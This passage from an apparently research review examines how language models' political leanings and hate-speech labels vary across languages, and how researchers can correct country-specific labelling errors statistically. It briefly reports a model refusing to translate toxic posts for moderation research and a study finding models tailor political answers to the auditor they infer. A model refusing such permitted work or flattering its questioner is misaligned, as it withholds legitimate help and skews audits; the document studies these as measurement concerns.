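*Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) suggests that auditors cannot predict these shifts from a model's origin. The study compared Google's Gemma 3 with three versions of it that other developers had adapted for Ukrainian or Russian speakers. On each of ten disputed subjects, such as Crimea, each model divided 100% between two opposing positions. When questioned in Russian, one of the Ukrainian-oriented models resisted Russian claims least, and the Russian-oriented model rejected them most firmly.

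Models do not necessarily adopt the views of the people who speak the language of the prompt. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put Swiss popular votes to nine models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. These votes have official texts in all four languages, which largely avoids the translation problem. GPT-5.4 gave almost the same answers in every language, while the answers of Mistral and Llama changed a great deal. But the differences between German and French answers did not follow the real voting gap between German-speaking and French-speaking cantons (a correlation of −0.23, which could be due to chance). Refusals also varied by language, with Gemini refusing most often in German, Grok in French and Mistral in Romansh.

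### State-controlled media in the training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) provides the best evidence on why language changes a model's answers. It argues that governments that control the press also shape the text models learn from, and that this affects answers most in the national language. Its evidence concerns open-ended answers, which people or other models compared in pairs.

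About 1.6% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of training text, shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Among documents mentioning particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Commercial models could also complete 3–10% of distinctive phrases from these articles, so their training data probably included such articles.

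The causal test used Llama 2 13B, a small open model with little Chinese in its training data. The researchers trained separate copies on news that the government had scripted, on other state-controlled news about the same subjects and dates, and on ordinary Chinese web text. After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text shifted answers in the same direction, but less. The language and the events covered therefore don't fully explain the effect of scripted news. The effect was strongest in Chinese, followed by languages with similar writing, such as Japanese.

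The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine assistants read both answers in one language, without knowing which was which, and picked the Chinese-prompted answer as more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions not about China, they picked it about half the time, which rules out the possibility that the model is simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

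Finally, the team compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The less free a country's press, the more often models described its government more favourably in the national language than in English. The pattern also held when Chinese or Spanish replaced English as the comparison. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including what ordinary people dare to write online. The Chinese experiments make the state-media explanation much more plausible, but they cannot show how much of the pattern it explains in other countries.

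The pattern persists in newer models. The project's *Cross-National Audit* page repeats the test with models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* calls the pattern for GPT-5.5 "unmistakable". The repeated test excludes questions that a model refused in either language. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so the DeepSeek result covers about two-thirds of the questions and probably misses some of the most sensitive ones.

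If state media change how a model writes about a government, they might also change how readily it labels criticism of that government as hostile or false. Auditors could test this by having the model label posts that criticise or praise a government, in the national language and in English. Posts about sport or foreign governments would serve as the control, as the questions about other countries did for GPT-3.5.

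### How much the questionnaire contributes

Critics of multilingual political tests argue that the form of the test produces much of the difference in results between languages. The most common test is the Political Compass, an online questionnaire with 62 statements. It places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian, both running from −10 to 10.

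Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave a political compass test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages. For each model, they sampled 300 combinations of language, instruction wording, answer format, option order and other settings to estimate the effect of each setting. Changing the language often shifted a model's score by about 0.5 to 0.8 points, and instruction wording and answer format also had substantial effects. When the prompt told a model to take a political position, such as left-libertarian, its answers stayed in the same general area of the compass in every language. Debevc and colleagues therefore interpret the shifts as measurement drift rather than different political reasoning in each language.

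Some faults in the questionnaire can affect scores far more than these shifts. A model that always chose the first option, "strongly disagree", whatever the statement, would score 4.36 on the authoritarian side. On the social scale, agreeing moves the score in one direction for 31 statements and in the other for only 12, so a model that agreed more readily in one language would appear to hold different politics in that language. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) adds that a model's answers partly reflect who it infers is asking. The language of the question may well affect that inference.

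Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri ran the most useful check on these objections in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). They gave the questionnaire to five models in English, Spanish and French, four times each. They then repeated the test with new machine translations, and again with paraphrases in all three languages. The table shows some of the shifts from English. Positive numbers mean further right or more authoritarian.

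| | Official translation | New translation | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, French, economic | +4.8 | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| GPT-3.5, Spanish, economic | +2.1 | +2.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, French, social | −2.4 | −2.0 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2, French, economic | −1.7 | −1.6 | −3.1 |
| Qwen-2.5, Spanish, economic | 0.0 | +0.6 | −1.5 |

GPT-3.5's answers shifted to the right in Spanish, but the shift vanished when the researchers paraphrased the statements. Checking the translation would not have exposed this problem. Nor would repeating the runs, because the shift was more than twice as large as the variation between runs. Paraphrasing the English questionnaire alone moved four of the five models 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right on the economic scale, as much as many of the differences between languages. With a different political test, language still affected the results, but often for other models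 or in another direction.

Other tests find smaller effects. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2026) tested models on 239 statements from voting-advice websites in five Western European languages. According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues, the six models that answered consistently enough to be included showed very few significant differences between languages. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) varied the order and symbols of the answers for more than thirty models and found language-specific behaviour only on certain questions. An average over a whole questionnaire can therefore hide a real difference on one subject, or make a difference on a few questions look general.

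The objection is weakest against studies that do not depend on one questionnaire. Waight and colleagues used free answers, control questions and real users' questions, so neither the order of options nor a general tendency to agree can explain their Chinese results. Vykopal and colleagues measured labels on real posts, although their results also depended heavily on the prompt. Chupilkin's paired statements account for a tendency to agree, but each statement had only one translation, so its wording could still have affected the results. Both a tendency to agree and wording could have affected the F-scale results.

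Even a sound political test may not predict how a model labels content. Debevc and colleagues also had their models label English hate speech while playing different political roles. The roles affected the results less than the model's size or the group under attack. A model whose questionnaire answers move to the left in French will not necessarily label French posts differently, and an auditor can find out only by testing the labels.

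## Correcting research findings for errors that differ by country

When tests show that a model's errors differ between countries, researchers can still use its labels. They can correct totals and comparisons using a suitable sample of hand-labelled texts from each country, although the corrected figures will be less precise than the raw ones appear.

### A false difference between two countries

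Suppose that 10% of posts are hostile in each of two countries, and that a model makes different errors in each.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts the model catches | 90% | 60% |
| Harmless posts it wrongly flags | 5% | 2% |
| All posts it labels hostile | 13.5% | 7.8% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 94.2% |

In country A, correct flags make up 9% of all posts and false flags 4.5%, so 13.5% of posts are flagged. In country B, the shares are 6% and 1.8%, for a total of 7.8%. A researcher who counted the labels would report 73% more hostility in country A. Labelling more posts would only make this false difference look more certain.

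Errors distort comparisons between countries less when the error rates are the same in each. If the model had country A's error rates in both countries, and 10% of posts were hostile in one and 20% in the other, it would label 13.5% and 22% as hostile. The measured difference would be 8.5 points instead of 10, but it would still reflect a real difference between the countries.

High accuracy does little to prevent bias when labelling errors vary with the thing under study. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, cite work by Ludwig and others showing that such errors can badly bias an estimate even when labels are 95% accurate. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a regression on labels that were 90% accurate and found that the 95% confidence intervals contained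 the true value only 40% of the time.

The distortion is worse when the content is rare, because false flags then outnumber correct ones, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains. If only 0.7% of posts in each country were hostile, the same model would flag 5.6% of posts in country A and 2.4% in country B.

### Working back from the error rates

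A researcher who knows the model's error rates can work backwards to the true share. The share of posts that the model labels hostile is

*p* = *rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*)

where *θ* is the true share of hostile posts, *r* the share of hostile posts that the model catches and *f* its false-positive rate. Solving for *θ* gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 1978 article by Rogan and Gladen:

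*θ* = (*p* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

The corrected rate is (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10 for country A and (0.078 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.10 for country B, so the difference between the uncorrected rates came from labelling errors.

The correction works only if the researcher estimates *r* and *f* separately in each country. Applying the average of the two countries' rates (75% and 3.5%) to both gives corrected shares of 14.0% and 6.0%, so the false gap grows from 5.7 points to 8.0. Using country A's rates for country B can reverse a real difference. If 12% of country B's posts were hostile, the model would label 9.0% of them hostile, and correcting with country A's rates would give 4.7%, less than half of country A's 10%.

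Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. A language model graded two other models' answers to exam questions, and Fiedler corrected both sets of grades with the same error rates. In biology, one corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. The same algebra applies to labelling posts, although the task is different.

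The formula also becomes unstable when *r* and *f* are close together. The large Qwen3Guard model flagged 22.9% of the hateful Hindi test sentences and 19.9% of the harmless ones. With those rates and a true share of 10%, underestimating *f* by one percentage point would raise the corrected share to about 33%, so labels this weak are not worth correcting.

Sampling error can push the formula's result below zero. Researchers then usually report zero, which raises the average estimate. In simulations of antibody surveys, *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found that the formula overestimated shares of 5% or less when the false-positive rate was 5% or more.

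The error rates in the formula have to come from posts like those the researcher is counting, not from a functional test suite. The same Qwen3Guard model had a false-positive rate of 26.2% on English test sentences that resemble hate. If it flagged 5% of ordinary posts, using that rate would give a negative estimate of the share that is hateful.

### Correcting with a random sample

A more general remedy needs no separate error rates. People label a random sample of the texts, and the researcher adjusts each text's label like this:

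*ỹ* = *ŷ* + (*R* / *π*)(*y* − *ŷ*)

Here *ŷ* is the model's label (1 for hostile, 0 for not hostile) and *y* is the human label. *R* is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, *π* is the probability that the text would enter the human sample, and *ỹ* is the corrected value. Texts outside the sample keep the model's label. For sampled texts, the correction multiplies any difference between the human and model labels by 1/*π*, because each sampled text stands for 1/*π* texts.

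Suppose each country has 10,000 posts and people label a random sample of 1,000, so *π* is 0.1. In country A, the model labels 1,350 posts hostile. A typical sample contains 10 hostile posts that the model missed and 45 harmless ones that it flagged. Counting each error ten times gives 1,350 + 100 − 450 = 1,000 hostile posts, or 10%. In country B, the same calculation gives 780 + 400 − 180, which is also 1,000.

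The corrected values are meaningful only when averaged. A missed hostile post gets a value of 10 and a wrongly flagged one gets −9, so nobody could use the values to decide whether to remove a particular post.

Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, applies this idea to averages, regressions and other statistics. For a share, it takes the average of the model's labels over all the texts and subtracts the average difference between model and human labels in the sample. The 95% margin of error is

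±1.96√(*σ*²<sub>diff</sub>/*n* + *σ*²<sub>model</sub>/*N*)

where *n* is the number of hand-labelled texts and *N* the number that only the model labelled. *σ*²<sub>diff</sub> is the variance of the difference between model and human labels, and *σ*²<sub>model</sub> is the variance of the model's labels. When *N* is very large, the second term almost vanishes, and the precision depends on the hand-labelled sample and on how often the model is wrong.

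If the model is wrong often enough, the interval can be wider than one from the hand labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by multiplying the model's contribution by a number chosen from the data, which falls towards zero when the model's labels are poor. The next table shows the margins of error for the two countries, each with a million posts and 1,000 random hand labels.

| Method | Country A | Country B |
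|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | ±1.9 points | ±1.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.7 points | ±2.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.4 points | ±1.5 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.2 points | ±1.4 points |

In country B, the Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than ignoring the model, because it uses the sample only to estimate the model's error rates and discards the sample's direct evidence of how common hostile posts are.

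Correction also widens the margin of error. The uncorrected gap is 5.7 points, with a margin of about 0.1 because it is based on two million labels. After prediction-powered inference, the gap is zero, with a margin of about 2.1. The first margin was misleadingly narrow because it accounted for chance in which posts the researcher collected but not for errors in the labels.

Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues developed, replaces *ŷ* in the formula with a better prediction of the human label. A small statistical model predicts this label from the language model's label and other information, such as the country. The researcher divides the texts into groups, often five, and predicts the labels in each group with a model trained on hand labels from the other groups. The researcher then uses the corrected values in an ordinary regression, for example of hostility on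 country and party.

The method gives valid results in large samples even if the model's guesses are poor, provided that the researcher knows every text's probability of selection and none is zero. Posts found by keyword search do not meet this condition. The study of politicians' tweets in 19 countries could not have used this correction with the labels it had, because six of its 16 languages had no human labels and its European labels came from Facebook posts.

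The model adds more precision when it is more accurate. Egami and colleagues estimated how common each label was in 17 datasets, using 100 hand labels. On a misinformation task, where the language model was 78% accurate, 95% intervals based on its raw labels contained the true share less than 1% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it 96% of the time. The corrected estimates had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for hand labels alone, which is about the same improvement as adding 35 hand labels. On a toxicity task, where the model was 57% accurate, the correction reduced the error only from 5.0 to 4.9.

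Neither method is always better. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, found that design-based supervised learning often removed more bias and was more precise, but its performance varied more between datasets. Researchers can also get more precise estimates by keeping the probability the model gives each label instead of only its final answer, according to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026).

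All these corrections move the estimate towards the human labels, so they carry over the coders' errors. If country B's coder is stricter than country A's, the corrected figures will overstate hostility in country B relative to country A. Chew and Williams (2026) offer a partial remedy in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*. Ordinary coders label the whole sample, an expert decides the final label for a random part of it, and a second correction adjusts the coders' labels towards the expert's. In their experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using only the expert's labels. The expert has to review some texts on which the coders agreed, since coders can share a mistake. For a comparison between countries, the experts also have to apply the same standard.

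### Dividing a labelling budget among languages

The best way to divide hand labels among languages depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. For a total across all languages, the standard method is Neyman allocation, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes as giving each group a number of labels proportional to its size times its standard deviation. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) shows that when the model's labels are part of the estimate, the relevant standard deviation is that of the difference between human and model labels. A language in which the model is nearly always right therefore needs few hand labels, even if its speakers' political views vary widely.

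The number of posts in each language hardly matters for a comparison between languages. Suppose the model disagrees with coders on 4% of posts in one language and 16% in another, and its errors are equally common in each direction. The first language has nine times as many posts as the second, and the researcher can afford 3,000 hand labels.

| Division of the labels | First language | Second language | Margin of error on the difference |
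|---|---|---|---|
| By number of posts | 2,700 | 300 | ±4.6 points |
| Equally | 1,500 | 1,500 | ±2.3 points |
| By standard deviation of the errors | 1,000 | 2,000 | ±2.1 points |

Dividing the labels among countries in proportion to their number of posts doubles the margin of error. An equal division is nearly as good as the ideal one, so it is a sensible default when nobody yet knows where the model fails.

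A pilot can show where the model fails, but a small one can mislead. *TS-Neyman* warns that a few unlucky labels may make one group look unusually variable, so that it gets too much of the budget. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) warns that a long pilot, on the other hand, leaves little money to act on what it finds. Its allocation rule also divides each group's share by the square root of the cost per label. If the second language would otherwise get twice as many labels as the first, but each of its labels cost four times as much, the two languages would get equal numbers.

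Within a language, labelling mostly flagged posts can be a mistake, though researchers often want to do it because hostile posts are easier to find there. With 1,000 labels per country in the two-country example, Neyman allocation would assign about 410 to flagged posts in country A but only about 150 in country B, where most of the uncertainty concerns hostile posts that the model missed. Under any allocation, unflagged posts need a real chance of selection, and the researcher has to record that chance to calculate the weights.

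### How often wrong labels lead to wrong conclusions

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labelling errors change a study's conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets with 18 models, collected 13 million labels and tested 2,361 hypotheses. Each hypothesis compared two parts of a dataset, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference that the human labels did not, failed to show one that the human labels did, or reversed its direction.

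By this measure, conclusions were wrong about 31% of the time with the best models and 50% with the smallest, hardly better than with random labels (53%). GPT-4o produced a false difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, it missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. On one task, even labels with an F1 of 0.96 led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time.

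Some of these errors are less serious than they sound, because a result counts as wrong even if its p-value only moves from 0.04 to 0.06. False differences were most common close to the significance threshold. The reversals are more serious. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Baumann and colleagues use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching wrong conclusions because of the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether by accident or on purpose. Someone choosing among the models they tested and a handful of prompts could have produced a statistically significant difference in 94% of the cases where none existed, and reversed 68% of the real differences. They recommend choosing the model and prompt in advance and reporting the results of every combination tried. In a study of several countries, this would prevent a researcher from trying prompts until the expected country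 came out as the most hostile.

They also compared 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the errors. Using human labels where available and the model's labels elsewhere still gave false differences 30–38% of the time. Using 100 human labels and no model labels reduced this to about 10%. Design-based supervised learning also reduced it greatly. Confidence-driven inference, which sends people the texts that the model has probably labelled wrongly and corrects for this uneven selection, reduced it to the intended 5%.

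However, correcting the mixture raised the share of differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels alone worked best on average, and led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time. The method of choosing texts for people to label made little difference.

This seems to contradict Egami and colleagues, who found that adding model labels improved precision. Dataset size may explain part of the conflict. None of the tasks used more than 10,000 texts, and 1,000 human labels could cover up to 70% of a dataset, so the model's labels could add little. A researcher with a million posts and 1,000 hand labels has more to gain from a correction, though still not much if the model is weak. It also helps to calculate the result from the hand labels alone, since a corrected estimate with a wider margin of error has no advantage over it.

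### Texts with no single right label

Every correction so far assumes that each text has a right label. Nakamura and colleagues, who had found that people and models struggle with the same texts, propose reporting a range instead when some texts fit more than one label. The lower end counts every ambiguous text as not hostile and the upper end counts every one as hostile:

(1/*N*) Σ(1 − *A*)*ŷ* ≤ *θ* ≤ (1/*N*) Σ[(1 − *A*)*ŷ* + *A*]

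*A* is 1 for an ambiguous text and 0 for a clear one, *ŷ* is the label a person or model gave the text, and *N* is the number of texts. The width of the range equals the share of ambiguous texts.

Suppose 80 of 1,000 posts in country C are clearly hostile and 100 are ambiguous, so the hostile share is between 8% and 18%. In country D, 200 of 1,000 are clearly hostile and 40 are ambiguous, so the share is between 20% and 24%. Country D has the higher share no matter how the ambiguous posts are classified. If only 120 of its posts were clearly hostile, its range would be 12% to 16%, which falls inside country C's, and it would be impossible to tell from the labels which country had the higher share.

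When there are too many posts to check by hand for ambiguity, researchers can use disagreement between models as a first estimate and correct it with a random sample. If models disagree on 800 of 10,000 posts, people might review 500 at random and find 15 ambiguous posts on which the models agreed and 10 clear ones on which they disagreed. Each reviewed post represents 20, so the corrected estimate is 800 + 20 × (15 − 10) = 900 ambiguous posts, or 9%. Each language needs its own review, because models that misunderstand Hindi in the same way may agree on posts on which Hindi speakers disagree.

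Nakamura and colleagues advise calling a text ambiguous whenever another label could reasonably be defended, because overlooking ambiguous texts makes the range too narrow. But if many texts are ambiguous, the range may be too wide to be useful. The basic version also assumes that clear texts are labelled correctly, which is doubtful in a language the model handles badly. A researcher can deal with both problems by having coders mark ambiguous posts in the random sample, then running the correction twice, once counting those posts as hostile and once as harmless.

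### When wrong labels train another system

Statistical correction fixes totals and comparisons but doesn't change individual labels, so it cannot help when those labels are used to train a classifier. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, examined this kind of training on the task of identifying hostility towards immigrants in German comments on the TikTok accounts of six political parties. They trained small classifiers on 3,800 labels from crowd workers, or on up to 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2 or Qwen3.5, and tested them on the same set of about 1,020 comments, each labelled by several people.

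The larger set of GPT-5.2 labels produced better classifiers than the human labels in three of four comparisons. In one of the three, the average F1 for hostile and other comments was 0.771 with the GPT-5.2 labels and 0.726 with the human labels. The GPT-5.2 labels cost $28 and the human labels $316. In the fourth comparison, the human labels produced the better classifier, with a score of 0.740 compared with 0.718.

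Classifiers with similar scores made different errors. Those trained on human or GPT-5.2 labels wrongly flagged about 2.1 comments for every hostile one they missed, whereas those trained on Qwen3.5 labels wrongly flagged 3.2. Classifiers trained on either model's labels were also more confident in their mistakes. With human labels, 2–14% of errors had a confidence above 90%, compared with 11–30% with GPT-5.2 labels and 21–39% with Qwen3.5 labels. A platform that sends only uncertain cases to moderators would therefore catch fewer of the errors if it used model labels.

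Some errors in the training labels depended on the subject of the comment. GPT-5.2 labelled a larger share of the comments on border control hostile than people did, by 49 percentage points, and Qwen3.5 did so by 55 points. Few comments were about border control, so these errors barely affected the overall scores, but a classifier that learned the pattern could suppress ordinary criticism of border policy.

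How the researchers asked for the labels also mattered. When they asked GPT-5.2 for a single overall judgement of each comment, the share of comments about welfare and economic competition that it labelled hostile was 29 percentage points higher than the share people labelled hostile. When they asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively, the gap fell to less than one point.

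The human labels were uncertain, with an alpha of 0.43 among the crowd workers on most of the test comments. The study covers one language, so it cannot show whether labels from the same model would produce equally good classifiers in others, such as Arabic or Hindi. To find out, a developer would need human test labels in each language, even if a model supplied all the training labels.

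## Reducing the differences

Statistical correction doesn't change individual labels, so it doesn't help a person whose harmless post the model flagged. Other remedies do change them, but most help some languages more than others, and a few increase the differences between languages. An auditor therefore has to measure every language's error rates again afterwards.

### Translating into English first

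English has the best-developed toxicity classifiers, so one remedy is to machine-translate each post into English and label the translation. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) tested this in 17 languages. For 16 of them, it compared translation with existing classifiers that handled the original language but were trained on a different kind of text, as is usual when nobody has labelled local posts. Translation gave a higher AUC in 13 of the 16.

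| Language | Best AUC on the original | Best AUC on the translation |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Thai | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Arabic | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Tamil | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Hindi | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Only nine of the thirteen wins for translation are clear, though some of those are large. The other four come from among Hebrew and the five Indian languages, where both methods scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. The five Indian test sets belong to one dataset, so scores this low may mean that its toxic and harmless labels were swapped. If they were, translation made the results slightly worse in those four languages. Translation beat classifiers trained on the same kind of local text in only three of seven languages.

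Translation also helped most in languages with plenty of online text and good translation systems, so it can widen the gap between these languages and others. The exception was a small general model, Llama 3.1 8B, which labelled translations more accurately than originals in six of seven low-resource languages. The same model sometimes refused to translate toxic posts. Further training on translation stopped the refusals in every case the researchers checked by hand, but an auditor should still count refusals, because the worst posts are the most likely to go unlabelled.

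Translating posts into English before labelling them works least well for slang and mixed languages. *Is Hate Lost in Translation?* (2024) found that GPT models detected hate against LGBTQIA+ people less well after translation into English, and that they did much worse on code-switched posts than on others. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) used human guidance in translating Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English, so that harmful slang kept its force, but it warns that implicit toxicity can disappear. The translation system also has to choose an English equivalent for a reclaimed word, and it may get a friendly remark flagged by choosing a slur or hide an insult by choosing a neutral word.

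The choice of translator also affects how many labels change. When Kara-Isitt and colleagues had each model translate Urdu posts and label both versions, 15.9–31.6% of the labels changed. They then had two outside systems translate 125 texts. With Google Translate, 12–15% of the labels changed, and with NLLB, an open system from Meta, 19–25% did.

Evidence conflicts on whether translating political texts before labelling them helps. In *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o predicted the votes of members of the European Parliament from their speeches with 84.2% accuracy, but with 78.1% accuracy after the speeches were translated. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025) found that the quality of translated speeches differed significantly between parties, so translation could add a party bias that the labelling model doesn't have.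 In *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society*, GPT-5 labelled Luxembourgish comments best from English translations, while DeepSeek did best with the originals.

Results on *SWARM* (2026), a dataset for detecting Russian propaganda in search results, are more reassuring, since switching between originals and translations changed F1 by at most 0.02. However, the human annotators had also worked from English translations, so the reference labels don't reflect anything lost in translation either.

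Translation is a sensible first choice for a language that translates well and has no labelled posts. It is a poor choice for code-switched text and, according to Dan and colleagues, for dialect.

### Writing the instructions in the text's language

Writing the instructions in the post's language takes little effort, but it doesn't reliably improve results. Vykopal and colleagues had found that prompts without examples worked better in English. This was usually true again when they tested pairs in which the post and the fact-checked claim were in different languages. The Qwen3 models benefited from instructions in the post's language only when the prompt included examples, whereas Gemma 3 12B benefited with most kinds of prompt.

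Localised instructions may help more when the task involves offensive material. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) asked models to detect culture-specific stereotypes. In the Chinese context, Mistral scored 0.428 with English instructions and 0.497 with localised ones. The study suggests that English instructions trigger a model's safety training more strongly, which interferes with the task. Even the better score is low, and each translation of a codebook risks changing a definition.

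### Asking the model to judge as someone else

A prompt can give the model a persona, such as a Nigerian, a woman or a conservative. The persona can change many labels without bringing them closer to the judgements of people in that group.

Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, tested this with the 16 personality types of the Myers–Briggs questionnaire. In a survey of 293 people, the ESFP and ENFP groups, which differ in one trait, each labelled more than 60% of 20 offensive tweets hateful. When a small Qwen model took on those two types, its labels differed on 63% of a larger set of tweets. People who scored as "feeling" tended to label more tweets hateful, but the models showed the opposite pattern, with "thinking" personas raising their confidence in that label. These models were small, and personality differs from nationality, but Saakyan and colleagues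 found that newer models also failed to predict the ratings of cultural groups reliably.

Training does not seem to supply the missing knowledge. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators in the United States, who rated texts for qualities such as offensiveness and politeness. One version of the model was given only the text, another was also given the annotator's age, gender, race and education, and a third was given the text and an identification number for the annotator.

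For annotators in its training data, the model predicted ratings of new texts somewhat better when given their demographic details and much better when given their ID numbers. Neither helped for new annotators. The demographic details had helped mainly when an annotator's combination of them was unique, so the model had been using them to identify individuals. Such a model cannot use labels from twenty Kenyans to predict how Kenyans in general would label a post.

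It can, however, estimate how those same twenty people would label thousands more posts. The version with identification numbers also better reproduced the spread of ratings on texts people disagreed about, while a group persona tends to give every member the same opinion. An auditor who wants to preserve minority views should therefore train on individual votes. The auditor should first choose the panel carefully, because the model will reproduce the panel's balance of people.

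### Training on local labels

Further training on posts labelled by local people has the largest measured effect. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) trained Llama 3 8B on hate-speech datasets in 14 languages. They made one model for each language, one for all the languages, and one for each group of languages in which training on one seemed to improve results in the others, such as Urdu, Hindi and Bengali. The table gives F1 scores for seven of the languages, with GPT-4o without this training for comparison.

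| Language | GPT-4o, no training | Trained on that language | Trained on all 14 | Trained on its group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Spanish | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Hindi | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Urdu | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Persian | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Malay | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Korean | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

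Training on each of the 14 languages separately cut the difference between the best and worst scores from 0.37 to 0.21. Pooling the training data raised it to 0.36, because English and Spanish gained while Persian and Malay lost 0.16 each. A developer who looked only at English would think that pooling had worked. Giving every language the same number of training posts recovered little of the loss in Persian and Malay.

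Training on related languages did best, but the gains in the study's table average 2.9 points over training on one language, not the 5.6 reported in its text. The researchers also chose the language groups by looking at scores on the same test posts, which favours this method.

When local labels are scarce, training data in a related language can be used instead. A model trained on Indonesian scored 0.79 in Persian, almost as high as the Persian model. Detection of open abuse transferred well between languages, but the Urdu model often missed Bengali sarcasm that the Bengali model caught. English is a weaker substitute where hate depends on particular words. In *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), the model trained only on English did notably badly on slurs in other languages.

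Bokaei and colleagues tested each model on the same dataset they had trained it on, so the scores partly reflect how well the model had learned the habits of the team that built the dataset. In *Translate, then Detect*, the best Russian classifier trained on the same dataset used for testing had an AUC of 0.97, while the best one not trained on that dataset had an AUC of 0.81. The datasets also define hate differently. The Turkish definition centres on threats and incitement to violence, while the Persian one includes hostility based on political beliefs or appearance. Models trained on them apply different rules, so a difference between the numbers of hateful posts they find in Turkish and Persian would reflect the rules as well as the posts.

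### Setting a threshold for each language

Setting a separate threshold for each language works well when a model ranks posts equally well in two languages but gives higher scores in one. If the model ranks posts less well in one language, changing the threshold only affects whether that language's speakers face more false positives or more false negatives.

Suppose a platform uses a model to detect hateful posts in two languages, with 10,000 posts in each, 500 of them hateful. The model's AUC is 0.97 in language A and 0.88 in language B, and its scores for hateful and harmless posts follow bell curves of equal width. In language A, the platform picks a threshold at which the model misses 10% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. It then has to choose a threshold for language B.

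| | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Language A | 50 (10%) | 950 (10%) |
| Language B, with A's false-positive rate | 170 (34%) | 950 (10%) |
| Language B, with A's miss rate | 50 (10%) | 3,230 (34%) |
| Language B, compromise | 100 (20%) | 1,900 (20%) |

If the platform equalises false positive rates, speakers of language B are no more likely than speakers of A to have a harmless post flagged, but more than three times as much hate reaches them. If it equalises miss rates instead, they get the same protection from hate but lose more than three times as many harmless posts. A compromise between the two leaves them worse off than speakers of A on both counts. The platform could match both rates only by making the labels in A less accurate, for example by replacing some of them at random, which would not help speakers of either language.

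The choice between equal false positives and equal misses should depend on what happens to a flagged post. If the post is deleted automatically, equal false positives protect speakers of language B from being silenced more often. If the post only goes to a moderator, equal misses are easier to defend, provided the platform hires enough people to read the extra 2,280 harmless posts. Sabadin and colleagues warn against considering only one kind of error, because raising a threshold to reduce false alarms for a dialect's speakers also reduces their protection from abuse.

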